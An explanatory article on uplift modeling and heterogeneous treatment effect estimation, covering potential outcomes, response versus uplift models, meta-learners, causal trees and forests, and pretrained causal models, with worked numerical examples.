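# Uplift Modeling and Causal Targeting: Predicting Whom an Intervention Will Move, and What This Means for AI Agents

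## What uplift modeling is and where it came from

Uplift modeling is a family of statistical methods for predicting how much an intervention, which statisticians call a treatment, will change a person's behavior. The treatment may be a coupon, a reminder, a phone call or an advertisement. A bank can use an uplift model to mail a loan offer only to the kinds of customers who are more likely to borrow if they receive it, and skip the kinds who would borrow anyway or be put off by the letter. Much of the early work took place in banks, phone companies and retailers. Doctors face the same problem when they want to know which patients benefit from radiotherapy, as do governments deciding whom to offer job training.

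Companies had long used response models to choose their targets. These models predict who will buy after receiving an offer, but they don't estimate whether the offer caused the purchase. Ranking customers by the offer's effect instead can reverse the order in which a company should contact them.

### One person, one outcome

Suppose a customer receives a coupon on Monday and buys a coat on Friday. The coupon caused the purchase only if she would not have bought the coat without it. Statisticians describe her situation with two *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is what she does if she gets the coupon and Y(0) is what she does if she does not, with 1 standing for a purchase and 0 for none. The effect of the coupon on her is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0), which is 1 if the coupon makes her buy, 0 if it changes nothing and −1 if it puts her off. Only one of the two outcomes happens, so we can never observe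 the effect on an individual customer.

In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He credited the framework to the statistician Donald Rubin, who applied it to causal questions in 1974, and added that Rubin would trace the ideas back to R. A. Fisher, the pioneer of randomized experiments.

Sometimes an assumption gets around the problem. In Holland's example, someone flicks a light switch on and then off, and assumes that nothing else in the room changed in between. He contrasts this with a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program and cannot then take the standard program as if that year had not happened. Customers are more like the fourth grader, because someone who read an offer in March has still read it in April.

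A company can't observe a coupon's effect on a single person, but it can estimate the average effect across many. It takes a large list of customers, tosses a coin for each, and mails the coupon only to those whose toss lands heads. The rest are the control group. The tosses are unrelated to customers' income, loyalty or plans, so if the list is long, both groups contain about the same share of people who would buy without a coupon. The control group's purchase rate therefore estimates what the mailed customers' rate would have been without the coupon, and the difference between the two groups' rates estimates the average effect.

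Holland warned that if effects vary a great deal between units, even a carefully estimated average may be irrelevant to the unit one cares about. To check whether the effect is constant, he suggested dividing the population into subpopulations and estimating the average effect in each. Uplift modeling also estimates effects for subpopulations, but its main goal is to find out how they differ.

### The definition

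The quantity that an uplift model estimates is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Y(1) and Y(0) are the two potential outcomes, and E is the expected value, here the average over a group of people. X is what the company knows about a customer before it decides on the treatment, such as age or past purchases, and x is one particular set of values, such as age 40 and a last purchase in June. The vertical bar means "among people for whom". The whole expression is the average effect of the treatment among people whose known characteristics match x. Statisticians call it the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. When the outcome is purchase or no purchase, the CATE is a difference in purchase rates, in percentage points.

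Nobody can compute the expression as it stands, because it contains both potential outcomes. With data from an experiment there is a substitute:

E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x],

where Y is what each person actually did and T is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for the control group. Zhang, Li and Liu (2021), in *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modelling and uplift modelling*, set out three conditions under which the two expressions are equal. Every kind of customer must have had some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of missing it. Among customers with the same x, who got the treatment must be unrelated to the potential outcomes. And one person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome. Random assignment secures the first two, but it does nothing about interference between people. If a mailed customer forwards the offer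 to a friend in the control group and the friend buys, the measured effect comes out too small. Zhang and colleagues observe that most of the uplift literature leaves all three conditions unstated.

Uplift remains an average even when x is very detailed. In a group with an uplift of four percentage points, no member has an effect of 0.04; each has an effect of 1, 0 or −1, and the model can't be used to tell which. The average is still the best available guess about an individual, in the sense that it has the smallest mean squared error. Ordinary machine-learning models are trained and tested on cases with known answers, but as Gutierrez and Gérardy (2016) point out in *Causal Inference and Uplift Modeling*, there are no known answers for uplift.

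### Three groups of customers

Imagine a shop with 3,000 customers in three groups of 1,000. The shop knows from a randomized trial on a much longer list how often each kind of customer buys with and without a letter.

| Group | Buys if mailed | Buys if not mailed | Uplift | Extra purchases if the shop mails all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 19% | +1 point | +10 |
| B | 6% | 2% | +4 points | +40 |
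| C | 8% | 10% | −2 points | −20 |

A response model ranks people by how likely they are to buy after a letter (the first column of figures), so it puts A first, then C, then B. An uplift model ranks them by the difference the letter makes, so it puts B first, then A, and C last as a group to avoid.

If the shop can afford 1,000 letters, the response model sends them to A and gains 10 purchases, while the uplift model sends them to B and gains 40. With 2,000 letters the response model adds group C and the gain turns into a loss of 10 purchases compared with mailing nobody. The uplift model adds group A and reaches 50. If the shop mails everyone, the two rankings no longer matter and the gain is 30. (Whether group A is worth the postage depends on costs and margins, which the example leaves out.)

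Those 30 extra purchases among 3,000 people amount to an average effect of one percentage point. The effect is also one point in group A, but it is four points in group B and negative in group C.

The same figures show what goes wrong without random assignment. Suppose the shop had mailed only group A, its good customers, and compared them with groups B and C combined. Group A would have bought at a rate of 20%, and the others at 6%. The letter would have appeared to add 14 percentage points, when its true effect in group A is one point.

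### Response models against uplift models

*Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees*, by Radcliffe and Surry, expresses the contrast in two formulas. A response model estimates the probability of purchase given x in the treated group. An uplift model estimates that probability minus the probability of purchase given x in the control group. Many companies already kept control groups, but they used them only to measure what a campaign had achieved and dropped them from the data when modeling whom to target next. They therefore targeted customers based on total sales, even though they judged campaigns by the extra sales they produced.

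Radcliffe and Surry blame the word "response" for part of the confusion, because it implies that the letter caused the purchase. Analysts count a customer as a responder if they bought within a set period after the mailing, such as six weeks, or used the code printed on the coupon. But a customer who has already decided to buy will also use a discount code. The shop then records a success, even though it paid for the letter and gave a discount on a sale it would have made anyway.

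*Generating Incremental Sales*, a 2007 company paper by Radcliffe, describes a bank campaign that shows how much this can matter. The bank first mailed an offer for a high-value product to an untargeted tenth of its customers. About 1.1% of the mailed customers bought, against 0.9% of the control group. For the second round, the bank mailed the 30% of customers whom a response model ranked highest. They bought at a very slightly lower rate than the controls, a difference well within chance. The model had found people who were going to buy anyway. In a later round, the bank chose about 30% of customers with an uplift model, and extra sales were about three times what random targeting would have produced at the same volume.

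This is good evidence that a response model can fail completely, because the control group in the second round was random. The evidence for the size of the gain is weaker because the two models ran in separate rounds, Radcliffe's business was selling the method, and he altered the numbers slightly for confidentiality, though he writes that the changes understate the effect.

Uplift models and response models sometimes give similar results. If nobody buys without a letter, the letter caused every purchase that follows it, so the response rate equals the uplift. Radcliffe also found several retail campaigns in which the mailing had the most effect on the people who were most inclined to buy. On his blog, Scientific Marketer (2007), he writes that the two models' results differ most when the change in behavior runs in the opposite direction to the underlying behavior, which is roughly the situation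 of groups A and B. He also concedes that uplift models are harder to fit, because a difference between two rates is noisier than either rate and control groups are often only a tenth the size of the mailed group. Uplift models sometimes do no better than response models, and they could do worse.

### Four types of customer

Two yes-or-no potential outcomes give four possible kinds of person, and Radcliffe's names for them are still used. *Persuadables* buy only if treated, *sure things* buy either way, *lost causes* buy in neither case, and *sleeping dogs* buy only if untreated. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to Targeted Advertising* (Chickering and Heckerman, 2000) had already described the same four groups, calling them persuadable, always-buy, never-buy and anti-persuadable.

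Even with a very good database, a company could not label each customer with one of the four types, because each behavior it can observe fits two of them.

| What happened | Types that fit |
|---|---|
| Mailed, bought | Persuadable or sure thing |
| Mailed, did not buy | Lost cause or sleeping dog |
| Not mailed, bought | Sure thing or sleeping dog |
| Not mailed, did not buy | Persuadable or lost cause |

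An experiment can't determine even the share of each type in a group. Group B buys at 6% with a letter and 2% without. That would happen if 4% of the group were persuadables, 2% sure things and the rest lost causes, but also if 6% were persuadables, 2% sleeping dogs and the rest lost causes. A larger experiment would estimate the two purchase rates more precisely but still not show which mix is the real one. In group A, anywhere from 10 to 200 of the 1,000 members could be persuadables.

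Chickering and Heckerman, who worked at Microsoft, thought it very unlikely that anyone would ever identify the types of individual customers, but showed that a company can decide whether to mail a group without knowing them. The purchase rate with a letter equals the combined share of sure things and persuadables, and the rate without a letter equals the combined share of sure things and sleeping dogs. A company can estimate both rates and use them, along with its costs and prices, to decide whether to mail the group.

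Radcliffe therefore also gives a "soft" version of the four types, in which he plots people by their probability of buying if treated and their probability of buying if not. Persuadables are then people whose probability of buying rises appreciably with treatment. In this looser sense, a marketer would call group B persuadable, although 940 of its 1,000 members do not buy even when the shop writes to them.

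A randomized comparison can show that sleeping dogs exist. If treatment lowers a group's average outcome, it must have pushed some members the wrong way, and in group C they make up at least 2%. The clearest real cases come from campaigns to keep customers from leaving, where the targets are often already unhappy and a call reminds them that they could cancel. Radcliffe and Surry describe a mobile operator whose retention campaign raised the rate of departures from 9% to 10%. The evidence from sales campaigns is weaker. Radcliffe often found negative effects among the lowest-ranked 10% or 20% of customers in the data he used to build his models, but the effects usually shrank when the models went into use.

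### Early history

Nicholas Radcliffe and Patrick Surry became interested in predicting the effect of marketing around 1996, while building analytical software at Quadstone, a company spun out of the University of Edinburgh. They published an outline in 1999 under the name "differential response analysis". The universities of Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt later described the work in a case study for Britain's national research assessment, REF's *Uplift modelling for improved customer targeting*, and said they knew of no earlier attempt to target customers on modeled incremental impact. Universities write such case studies to claim credit, though no source here contradicts them.

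Others soon reached the idea, apparently independently. In a 2000 paper, Chickering and Heckerman used an experiment in which Microsoft mailed an advertisement for its MSN online service to about 90% of a random sample of people who had registered Windows 95, and sent nothing to the rest. Their data had about 110,000 records, with 15 facts about each person from the registration form. Victor Lo, who worked in direct marketing at Fidelity Investments, published his "true lift" model in 2002. Behram Hansotia and Brad Rukstales used the term "incremental value modeling" at about the same time, and Kim Larsen at Charles Schwab later used "net lift". Radcliffe and Surry complain that nearly every group invented its own terms.

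Secrecy also slowed the field, because Quadstone, which sold uplift software and consulting from about 2000, kept the details of its algorithm confidential. Radcliffe did not announce a paper describing the algorithm in full until 2011, on Scientific Marketer. The algorithm grows a decision tree, which repeatedly splits customers into smaller groups, and it chooses splits based on the difference in uplift between the resulting groups. Meanwhile, Piotr Rzepakowski and Szymon Jaroszewicz had developed their own uplift trees, which they published in 2010 and extended in 2012.

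Separately, statisticians and economists starting from Rubin's potential outcomes arrived at the same quantity, which they called heterogeneous treatment effects, meaning effects that differ between people. Zhang and colleagues call the two communities "surprisingly isolated", but the two groups' methods sometimes coincided. Gutierrez and Gérardy show that, for yes-or-no outcomes in a randomized experiment, the rule that the economists Susan Athey and Guido Imbens used in 2015 to split their "causal trees" is the same up to a constant as one that Rzepakowski and Jaroszewicz had already proposed.

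The two lines of work differ mainly in the data they expect. Uplift modelers assume a randomized experiment. The statisticians and economists state their assumptions and also apply their methods to ordinary records, provided that X captures everything that influenced both who got the treatment and how they would have behaved with or without it. No analysis of the records alone can confirm this.

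## How the models estimate each person's uplift

In a randomized experiment with plenty of people of each kind, you can estimate the uplift for each kind by subtracting the control group's purchase rate from the treated group's. Companies rarely have enough people to do this. Microsoft's MSN mailing produced about 110,000 records with 15 facts about each person. If every fact had been a yes or a no, there would have been 32,768 possible combinations, with an average of about three people in each. Only about a tenth of the people were in the control group, so most combinations would have had no controls.

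The estimators learn from people who are similar but not identical, as any machine-learning prediction does. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) describes several of them as meta-learners, which are recipes for turning an ordinary prediction method into an estimator of uplift. That method can be a linear regression, a neural network or a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

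In the formulas below, W is 1 for a person who received the treatment and 0 for a control. It replaces the T of the earlier formula because "T" is also the name of an estimator. μ₁(x) is the average outcome of people with characteristics x if they get the treatment, and μ₀(x) is their average outcome if they don't. The uplift τ(x) is μ₁(x) − μ₀(x). The *propensity score* e(x) is the probability that a person with characteristics x gets the treatment. If a fair coin flip decides who gets the treatment, e(x) is 0.5 for everyone.

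### One model or two

The simplest recipe is the S-learner, with S for "single". It fits one model μ(x, w) to everybody's data, with the treatment marker as one more input column. To estimate a customer's uplift, the analyst asks the model for two predictions, one with the marker set to 1 and one with it set to 0, and subtracts:

τ(x) = μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0).

*Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) traces the idea to Victor Lo's 2002 work on "true lift" in marketing and to epidemiology, where it is called g-computation.

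An S-learner treats W as only one column among many. Past purchases usually predict buying far better than a single letter does, and a method that drops weak predictors may drop W, which makes the estimated uplift exactly zero for everyone. Künzel and colleagues found something similar in data from a Miami canvassing experiment, in which David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested whether ten-minute doorstep conversations reduce prejudice against transgender people. In the final sample of 501 people, the conversations raised tolerance by 0.22 points on a scale from about −2.3 to 2, roughly three times the standard error. An S-learner built on random forests estimated a much lower average effect, and almost none of its individual estimates differed significantly from zero. People's answers to an earlier survey predicted their later answers so well that the trees split mostly on the earlier answers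 and seldom on the treatment. This tendency helps if the true effect is zero for most people.

The T-learner ("two") makes it impossible to lose the treatment. It fits one model to the treated people and another to the controls, and subtracts the second from the first:

τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x).

Each of these models learns to predict purchases rather than uplift. Zhao, Fang and Simchi-Levi (2017), in *Uplift Modeling with Multiple Treatments and General Response Types*, point out that when uplift follows a different pattern from the response, the two models mostly fit the response. Noisy data and weak uplift make this worse, and in their experience practical problems usually have both. Suppose 20% of a group buys with a letter and 19% without. An error of one point is small for a model that predicts purchases, but if the two models are each off by one point in opposite directions, the estimated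 uplift is either 3 points or −1, when the truth is 1.

The errors can also be systematic. Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, discuss the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that shrinks its coefficients toward zero. When one lasso is fitted to the treated group and another to the untreated group, each shrinks its coefficients separately, and by different amounts if one group is larger. Even when the treatment has no effect, the two sets of coefficients can differ, and subtracting one model's predictions from the other's then shows differences in uplift that don't exist.

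Künzel and colleagues illustrate this with ten treated people, many controls, and a true effect of 1 for everybody. Outcomes in the control group jump at a certain value of x, and the control model has enough data to fit the jump. With only ten treated people, it is reasonable to fit a straight line to the treated group. The estimated effect is the difference between the two models, so it also jumps at that value of x, even though the true effect is constant. The T-learner does best when outcomes with and without the treatment have nothing in common, so that modeling the groups together would not help.

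### The X-learner

Künzel and colleagues proposed the X-learner for cases where one group is much larger than the other, or where the uplift is simpler than the behavior underneath it. It begins with the T-learner's two models and uses each to fill in the outcome that nobody observed in the other group. For a treated person the imputed effect is the actual outcome minus the predicted outcome without treatment, Y − μ₀(x). For a control it is the predicted outcome with treatment minus the actual one, μ₁(x) − Y. The analyst then fits a model to the treated people's imputed effects, giving τ₁(x), and another to the controls' imputed effects, giving τ₀(x). The final estimate is a weighted average:

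τ(x) = g(x) τ₀(x) + (1 − g(x)) τ₁(x),

where the weight g(x) is usually the propensity score.

In the shop example, 6% of group B buy with a letter and 2% buy without one. A customer who got the letter and bought has an imputed effect of 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, and one who got it and didn't buy has 0 − 0.02 = −0.02. With 60 buyers among 1,000 customers who got the letter, these effects average 0.04, the true uplift. For customers who got no letter, the imputed effect is 0.06 − 1 = −0.94 for buyers and 0.06 − 0 = 0.06 for the rest. With 20 buyers in 1,000, these effects also average 0.04.

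The weights matter when the groups are unequal. If only 1% of people got the treatment, g is 0.01 and nearly all the weight falls on τ₁. That estimate relies on the control model, which had plenty of data, and it needs the few treated people only to learn the uplift itself, which is often a simple function. Where the uplift is a straight-line function of x, Künzel and colleagues proved that the X-learner's expected squared error is at most a constant times

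m^(−a) + 1/n,

with m controls, n treated people, and a number a that measures how fast the control group's behavior can be learned. For the T-learner the corresponding terms are m^(−a) and n^(−a). When outcomes vary smoothly with one characteristic but follow no known formula, a is 2/3. With 1,000 treated people, the second term is then 0.01 for the T-learner and 0.001 for the X-learner, constants aside.

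A large sample can make the choice of learner irrelevant. In an experiment on mailings that pressed Michigan residents to vote, with 191,243 controls and 38,218 treated people, the S-, T- and X-learners gave similar estimates. When Künzel and colleagues simulated smaller samples from the same data, the T-learner performed worse than the other two.

The X-learner still depends on its outcome models. If μ₀ is wrong for some kind of customer, the imputed effects of all treated customers of that kind are wrong too. The propensity score doesn't correct these errors because it is used only as a weight.

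### The transformed outcome

Another approach does without outcome models altogether. It gives each person a number whose average, among people with the same characteristics, is the uplift. The number is

Y* = Y(W − e) / (e(1 − e)).

For a treated person W is 1, so W − e is 1 − e, and the expression reduces to Y/e. For a control it reduces to −Y/(1 − e). Among people with characteristics x, a share e got the treatment and a share 1 − e did not, so the average of Y* is

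e × μ₁(x)/e − (1 − e) × μ₀(x)/(1 − e) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x).

The probabilities cancel, leaving the uplift. An analyst can therefore calculate Y* for everyone and train any off-the-shelf prediction method to predict it.

With e = 0.5, a treated buyer counts as +2, an untreated buyer as −2, and everyone who didn't buy as 0. If the shop runs an experiment on group B with 1,000 people in each arm, there are 60 treated buyers and 20 untreated ones. The total is 120 − 40 = 80, and the average is 80/2,000 = 0.04, which equals the group's uplift of 6% − 2%.

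The individual labels are noisy, though. Of the 2,000 people, 1,920 have a label of 0, and the other 80 have labels fifty times the size of the average. The standard deviation is about 0.4, ten times the uplift to be estimated. Unequal groups increase the noise. If the shop mails 90% of the list and keeps 10% as controls, each buyer in the control group has a label of −10 and each mailed buyer has one of about 1.1, so one or two chance purchases among the controls can change the estimate for a whole type of customer.

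Another source of noise is unrelated to the treatment's effect. Imagine 20 customers who each spend $100 whether or not they get a letter, and suppose the coin happened to send letters to 11 of them. Those 11 have labels of +$200 and the other 9 have −$200, so the labels average $20. The true uplift is zero, which is also the difference between the two groups' average spending. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, explain that the average of Y* equals the difference in group averages only if the treated share of the subgroup is exactly e. In small subgroups it seldom is, and the resulting error is worse when the outcome is large compared with the uplift.

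### The R-learner

The $20 of false uplift came from the $100 that everyone was going to spend anyway. Nie and Wager's R-learner removes that amount first. Let m(x) be the average outcome of people with characteristics x, treated and untreated together, so that m(x) = μ₀(x) + e(x)τ(x). A person's actual outcome is μ₀(x) + Wτ(x) plus noise, and subtracting m(x) gives

Y − m(x) = (W − e(x)) τ(x) + noise.

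On the left is how far the outcome differed from what one would expect. W − e(x) is how far the treatment differed from what one would expect, and τ(x) is the factor that connects the two. Peter Robinson used this decomposition in 1988, and the R in the name stands for him as well as for "residual", the statistician's word for what is left over after a prediction. The R-learner estimates m and e with any prediction methods and then looks for the function τ that makes the sum of

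((Y − m(x)) − (W − e(x)) τ(x))²

over all people as small as possible, usually with a penalty on complicated functions. In the spending example every customer's outcome residual is zero, so the estimated uplift is zero too, however unevenly the coin fell.

A flexible model trained on data that includes a customer's purchase will predict that purchase too well, and the residual will be too small. Nie and Wager therefore split the data into five or ten parts and predict the outcomes and treatments in each part using models trained on the other parts, a procedure called cross-fitting.

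Separating the steps lets the analyst use a different method for each. Nie and Wager tested this on data from a study of paid phone calls urging people to vote. The calls had no detectable effect, so they added an artificial effect of known size. The best combination used boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, to estimate m and e, and the plain lasso to estimate the uplift. Its mean squared error was 0.00047, against 0.00123 when boosting also estimated the uplift and 0.00405 for a Bayesian tree method that modeled everything flexibly. Past voting and age affect turnout in complicated ways, but the uplift was small enough that a simple, slightly biased model of it was more accurate than a noisy one.

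Nie and Wager proved that, for one version of the method, the error shrinks as fast as it would if m and e were known exactly. The proof assumes that the errors in both m and e shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so that they more than halve each time the sample grows sixteenfold.

### The doubly robust learner

The doubly robust learner, or DR-learner, lets a good estimate of one ingredient make up for a poor estimate of the other. Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, starts with the T-learner's answer and adds a correction that looks like the transformed outcome:

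φ = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + (Y − μ_W(x)) (W − e(x)) / (e(x)(1 − e(x))).

Here μ_W(x) is the prediction for whichever arm the person was in. The correction applies the transformed outcome's weights to the prediction error Y − μ_W(x) instead of to Y itself. Kennedy's procedure estimates e on one part of the data and the two outcome models on another, then calculates φ for everyone in a third part and fits a model that predicts φ from x. It can then rotate the roles of the three parts and average the results, so that every part is used for every step.

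Suppose the outcome models predict that 10% of group B will buy with a letter and 2% without, but the actual rate with a letter is 6%. The T-learner would estimate an uplift of 8 points. The DR-learner corrects this estimate using the prediction errors. The mailed customers' errors average −4 points, which becomes −8 after weighting by 1/0.5, because half the group was mailed. The controls' errors average zero, so the correction averages −4 points across the whole group. This brings the estimate down from 8 points to the true uplift of 4.

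Kennedy proved that, up to constant factors, the squared error of the DR-learner exceeds that of an ideal estimator given both potential outcomes by at most the squared error in e multiplied by the squared error in the outcome models. If each is off by 0.1, the excess is on the order of 0.0001. In a randomized experiment the company knows e exactly, so the product is zero however bad the outcome models are. Bad models still make the estimates less precise, and Kennedy's simulations suggest how much good ones can help. In the simulations, the true uplift was zero everywhere, but the outcome was a jagged function of x, and treatment was much more common on one side of the range than on the other. Over 500 simulated datasets, the doubly robust estimates had nearly 20 times less variance than estimates from the transformed outcome.

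The correction helps less when purchases are rare. With correct models for group B, a mailed buyer's label falls only from 2 to 1.92, because no model can predict which 6 customers in 100 will buy. Spending, voting and survey answers are easier to predict, so the correction helps more there. Newer estimators haven't made the older ones obsolete. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) calls the X- and R-learners strong choices, citing earlier simulation studies, and uses them as baselines.

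### Trees and forests

Causal trees change the prediction method itself, whereas meta-learners change only what the method predicts. An ordinary decision tree divides people using yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 40, each chosen to make the predicted outcomes on the two sides differ as much as possible. The causal tree of Athey and Imbens instead uses the questions that make the predicted *effects* differ as much as possible. Within each final group, or leaf, the predicted effect is the average outcome of the treated people minus that of the controls.

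Nobody can observe the true effects, but Athey and Imbens showed that a split can be scored from the estimates alone. The tree maximizes the average squared predicted effect. Since a split barely changes the overall average effect, this amounts to maximizing the variance of the predictions. If the experiment measures each rate accurately, separating the shop's three groups raises the score because their uplifts differ (+1, +4 and −2 points).

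| Split | Uplift on each side | Average squared uplift | Purchases if the shop mails only sides with positive uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | 1 | 340 |
| A from B and C | +1 and +1 | 1 | 340 |
| B from A and C | +4 and −0.5 | 5.5 | 350 |
| C from A and B | −2 and +2.5 | 5.5 | 360 |

An ordinary tree would separate A first because A buys far more than the others. That split scores zero in the causal tree. The other two splits have equal scores, and either would be a good first split.

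Zhao and colleagues instead choose the split that most raises the expected outcome if each side then gets the treatment that works best for it. The last column of the table shows this score, and their tree would separate C first. The rule also works with several treatments, such as three versions of an email.

Small groups produce extreme differences by chance, so maximizing the squared effects would go on splitting forever. Athey and Imbens subtract a penalty from the score:

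(2/N) × the sum over leaves of (S₁²/p + S₀²/(1 − p)),

where N is the number of people, p is the treated share, and S₁² and S₀² are the variances of the outcome among the treated and the controls in that leaf. A new split has to raise the average squared effect by more than it adds in noise. Earlier uplift trees handled this in various ways. Rößler, Guse and Schoder (2022), in *The Best of Two Worlds*, describe how an early rule, which simply maximized the gap in uplift between the two sides, kept splitting into ever smaller leaves because the gap is never negative. They propose subtracting the uplift of the group before the split.

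The penalty does not correct the bias that comes from using the same data to choose groups and estimate their uplift. A tree searches through many possible groups, and some look responsive by chance. If the data used to pick a group are also used to estimate its uplift, the estimate will be too high. Athey and Imbens call a tree *honest* if it uses one part of the data to choose the splits and a separate part to estimate the effect in each leaf. The luck that shaped the groups doesn't carry over to the second part, so ordinary confidence intervals are valid there. The drawback is that each step has a smaller sample. In their simulations, honest trees had confidence intervals that contained the true effect as often as they should, and lost little accuracy.

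A single tree gives everyone in a leaf the same estimate, so estimates change abruptly at the boundaries. A causal forest grows many trees, each from a different random draw of the data, and averages their predictions. Someone just inside a boundary in one tree will be well inside a leaf in another, so the average changes more smoothly. Wager and Athey introduced the method in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015). They designed it to give valid confidence intervals because they were concerned about researchers searching through subgroups and reporting only those with extreme results. A later version computes Robinson's residuals before growing the trees, which reduces bias when some kinds of people were more likely to be treated than others.

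Single causal trees are popular, but their theoretical guarantees are limited. According to *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022), even honest causal trees can be inconsistent for some values of x if they are shallow, so the estimates for people with those values may not approach the truth however much data the company collects. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) attributes the problem to the greedy way trees grow, choosing the best available split at each step. A tree can still be useful for dividing customers into a few segments, but it is a poor basis for claims about a particular customer.

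### Treatment effect projection

The transformed outcome, Y*, is too noisy to be a good label, but it is useful for choosing between uplift models. A model's average squared distance from Y* equals its average squared distance from the true uplift plus the noise in Y*, which is the same for every model. On a large enough sample, the model closest to Y* is therefore also the closest to the true uplift, which is never observed.

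Treatment effect projection uses this to decide how much to smooth. To estimate a customer's uplift, it first finds her nearest neighbors, the K treated customers and K controls most similar to her, and subtracts the controls' average outcome from the treated customers' average. A small K gives noisy estimates, and a large one blurs real differences between people. The method picks the K whose estimates come closest to Y*. It then fits a second model, such as a lasso, to predict these estimates from the customers' characteristics. This step, the projection, smooths the estimates further. In one application, to a catalog mailing, the best K was 2,225, so each customer's estimate compared 2,225 treated neighbors with 2,225 untreated ones. Such a large K suggests that individual differences in uplift are faint.

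### Models pretrained on simulated data

Each of these methods must be trained from scratch on every new dataset. Since 2025, several research groups have instead trained neural networks once, on simulated experiments, and then applied them to real data without further training. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) is an introduction to the approach.

To train the network, a program generates an artificial population, with characteristics, a rule for who gets the treatment, and outcomes with and without it. The program gives the network the records of some of these people, with only one outcome each, as in a real experiment. The network predicts the treatment's effect on others from the same population, and the program, which has both outcomes for everyone, corrects the network's weights. It then repeats the process with a new population. To use the trained network,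 a company enters its own experimental records and the customers it wants estimates for, and gets the estimates in a single pass. *Do-PFN* (2025) describes this approach as learning a mapping from an entire dataset to a prediction. PFN stands for prior-data fitted network, and the "prior" is the collection of artificial populations.

The models differ mainly in the populations they learn from. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) explains that CausalPFN, also from 2025, trains only on populations in which the recorded characteristics account for everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Do-PFN trains on many causal structures, and the user doesn't have to specify which one applies. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) adds that the later CausalFM covers two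 further situations in which hidden causes exist but the effect can still be estimated from the data. According to the same paper, none of these models can flag an effect that the data cannot determine.

Stith and colleagues, who work at Layer 6 AI and TD Bank, report that pretrained causal models are faster and more accurate than traditional estimators. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, published in the same month, September 2026, reports less favorable results. It compared these models with older methods that use TabPFN, a general pretrained model for predicting columns in tables. When the recorded characteristics were enough to explain who got the treatment, the DR-learner with TabPFN scored 0.143 and the X-learner with TabPFN scored 0.153, where lower is better. CausalPFN scored 0.208, CausalFM 0.233 and Do-PFN 0.360. The scores varied by about 0.03 to 0.07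 either way, so the gap between CausalPFN and the older methods is suggestive at best. Under the most severe test conditions, CausalFM caught up, scoring 0.273 against 0.268 to 0.308 for the three methods built on TabPFN.

Developers of general models are also applying them to uplift. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports strong results for ranking customers by uplift with the model as an S- or T-learner, on marketing datasets of up to 50,000 people, although its predecessor did better on RealCause, another benchmark. The weak point may be the propensity score, e. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance* (2026) tested pretrained models inside doubly robust estimators of average effects. The models were competitive in simple settings, but their estimates of e showed signs that they had memorized who got the treatment. This should matter little for a company that ran its own experiment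 and knows e.

A pretrained model also carries assumptions from its simulated training populations into every estimate. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) calls the resulting error "prior-induced confounding bias". If the simulated customers differ systematically from real ones, the estimates are skewed toward the simulated ones, and a user who sees only the estimates can't easily tell.

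Existing models learn from one outcome per simulated person, although the simulator produces outcomes both with and without the treatment. The newest proposal, *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026), trains the networks on both. Much of what makes one person's outcome unusual, such as a large household budget, affects both, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. A model that learns from pairs can therefore learn the effect from fewer people.

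### When assignment was not random

Companies often have years of records from campaigns in which staff or an algorithm chose whom to treat. All these estimators will produce numbers from such records, but the numbers may not measure uplift because treatment wasn't assigned at random.

Zhang and colleagues show how uplift estimates go wrong when something outside the records influenced both the treatment and the outcome. They write the true uplift as the observed difference plus two corrections, each of which contains an outcome that nobody saw. Suppose a salesperson sends letters to half of the customers with a given x, choosing those who seemed keen in conversation, and nobody records which ones seemed keen. The keen half would have bought at 10% without a letter and the others at 4%, and a letter adds two points for either group. The records show 12% against 4%, an apparent uplift of 8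 points. The correction needed to reach the true 2 is 6 points, but calculating it requires knowing how the keen customers would have behaved without a letter and how the others would have behaved with one. Stith and colleagues show more generally that different causal processes can generate the same records, so no amount of data will tell them apart. An X-learner, a causal forest and a DR-learner would all estimate an uplift of 8 points here, and more data would only narrow the uncertainty around that estimate.

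If the records contain the factors that influenced assignment, the estimators can correct for them. In the phone-call study, the experimenters randomized separately by state and by how competitive the election was, so the probability of being assigned a call varied. A simple comparison of voters who were and weren't assigned a call gave an effect of 4 percentage points on turnout. Nie and Wager report that any effect was smaller than 1 point after accounting for the different probabilities.

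Overlap is the condition that every kind of customer had some chance of landing in either group. Data that barely meet this condition also cause problems, which differ by estimator. When the propensity e is 0.01, the DR-learner multiplies a treated person's prediction error by 100, so a handful of people can dominate the estimate. The R-learner weights people by (W − e)², which averages about 0.01 at that propensity and 0.25 for a coin toss. It therefore hardly uses such people and estimates their uplift from other kinds of customers, which makes the estimate look stable and can be misleading.

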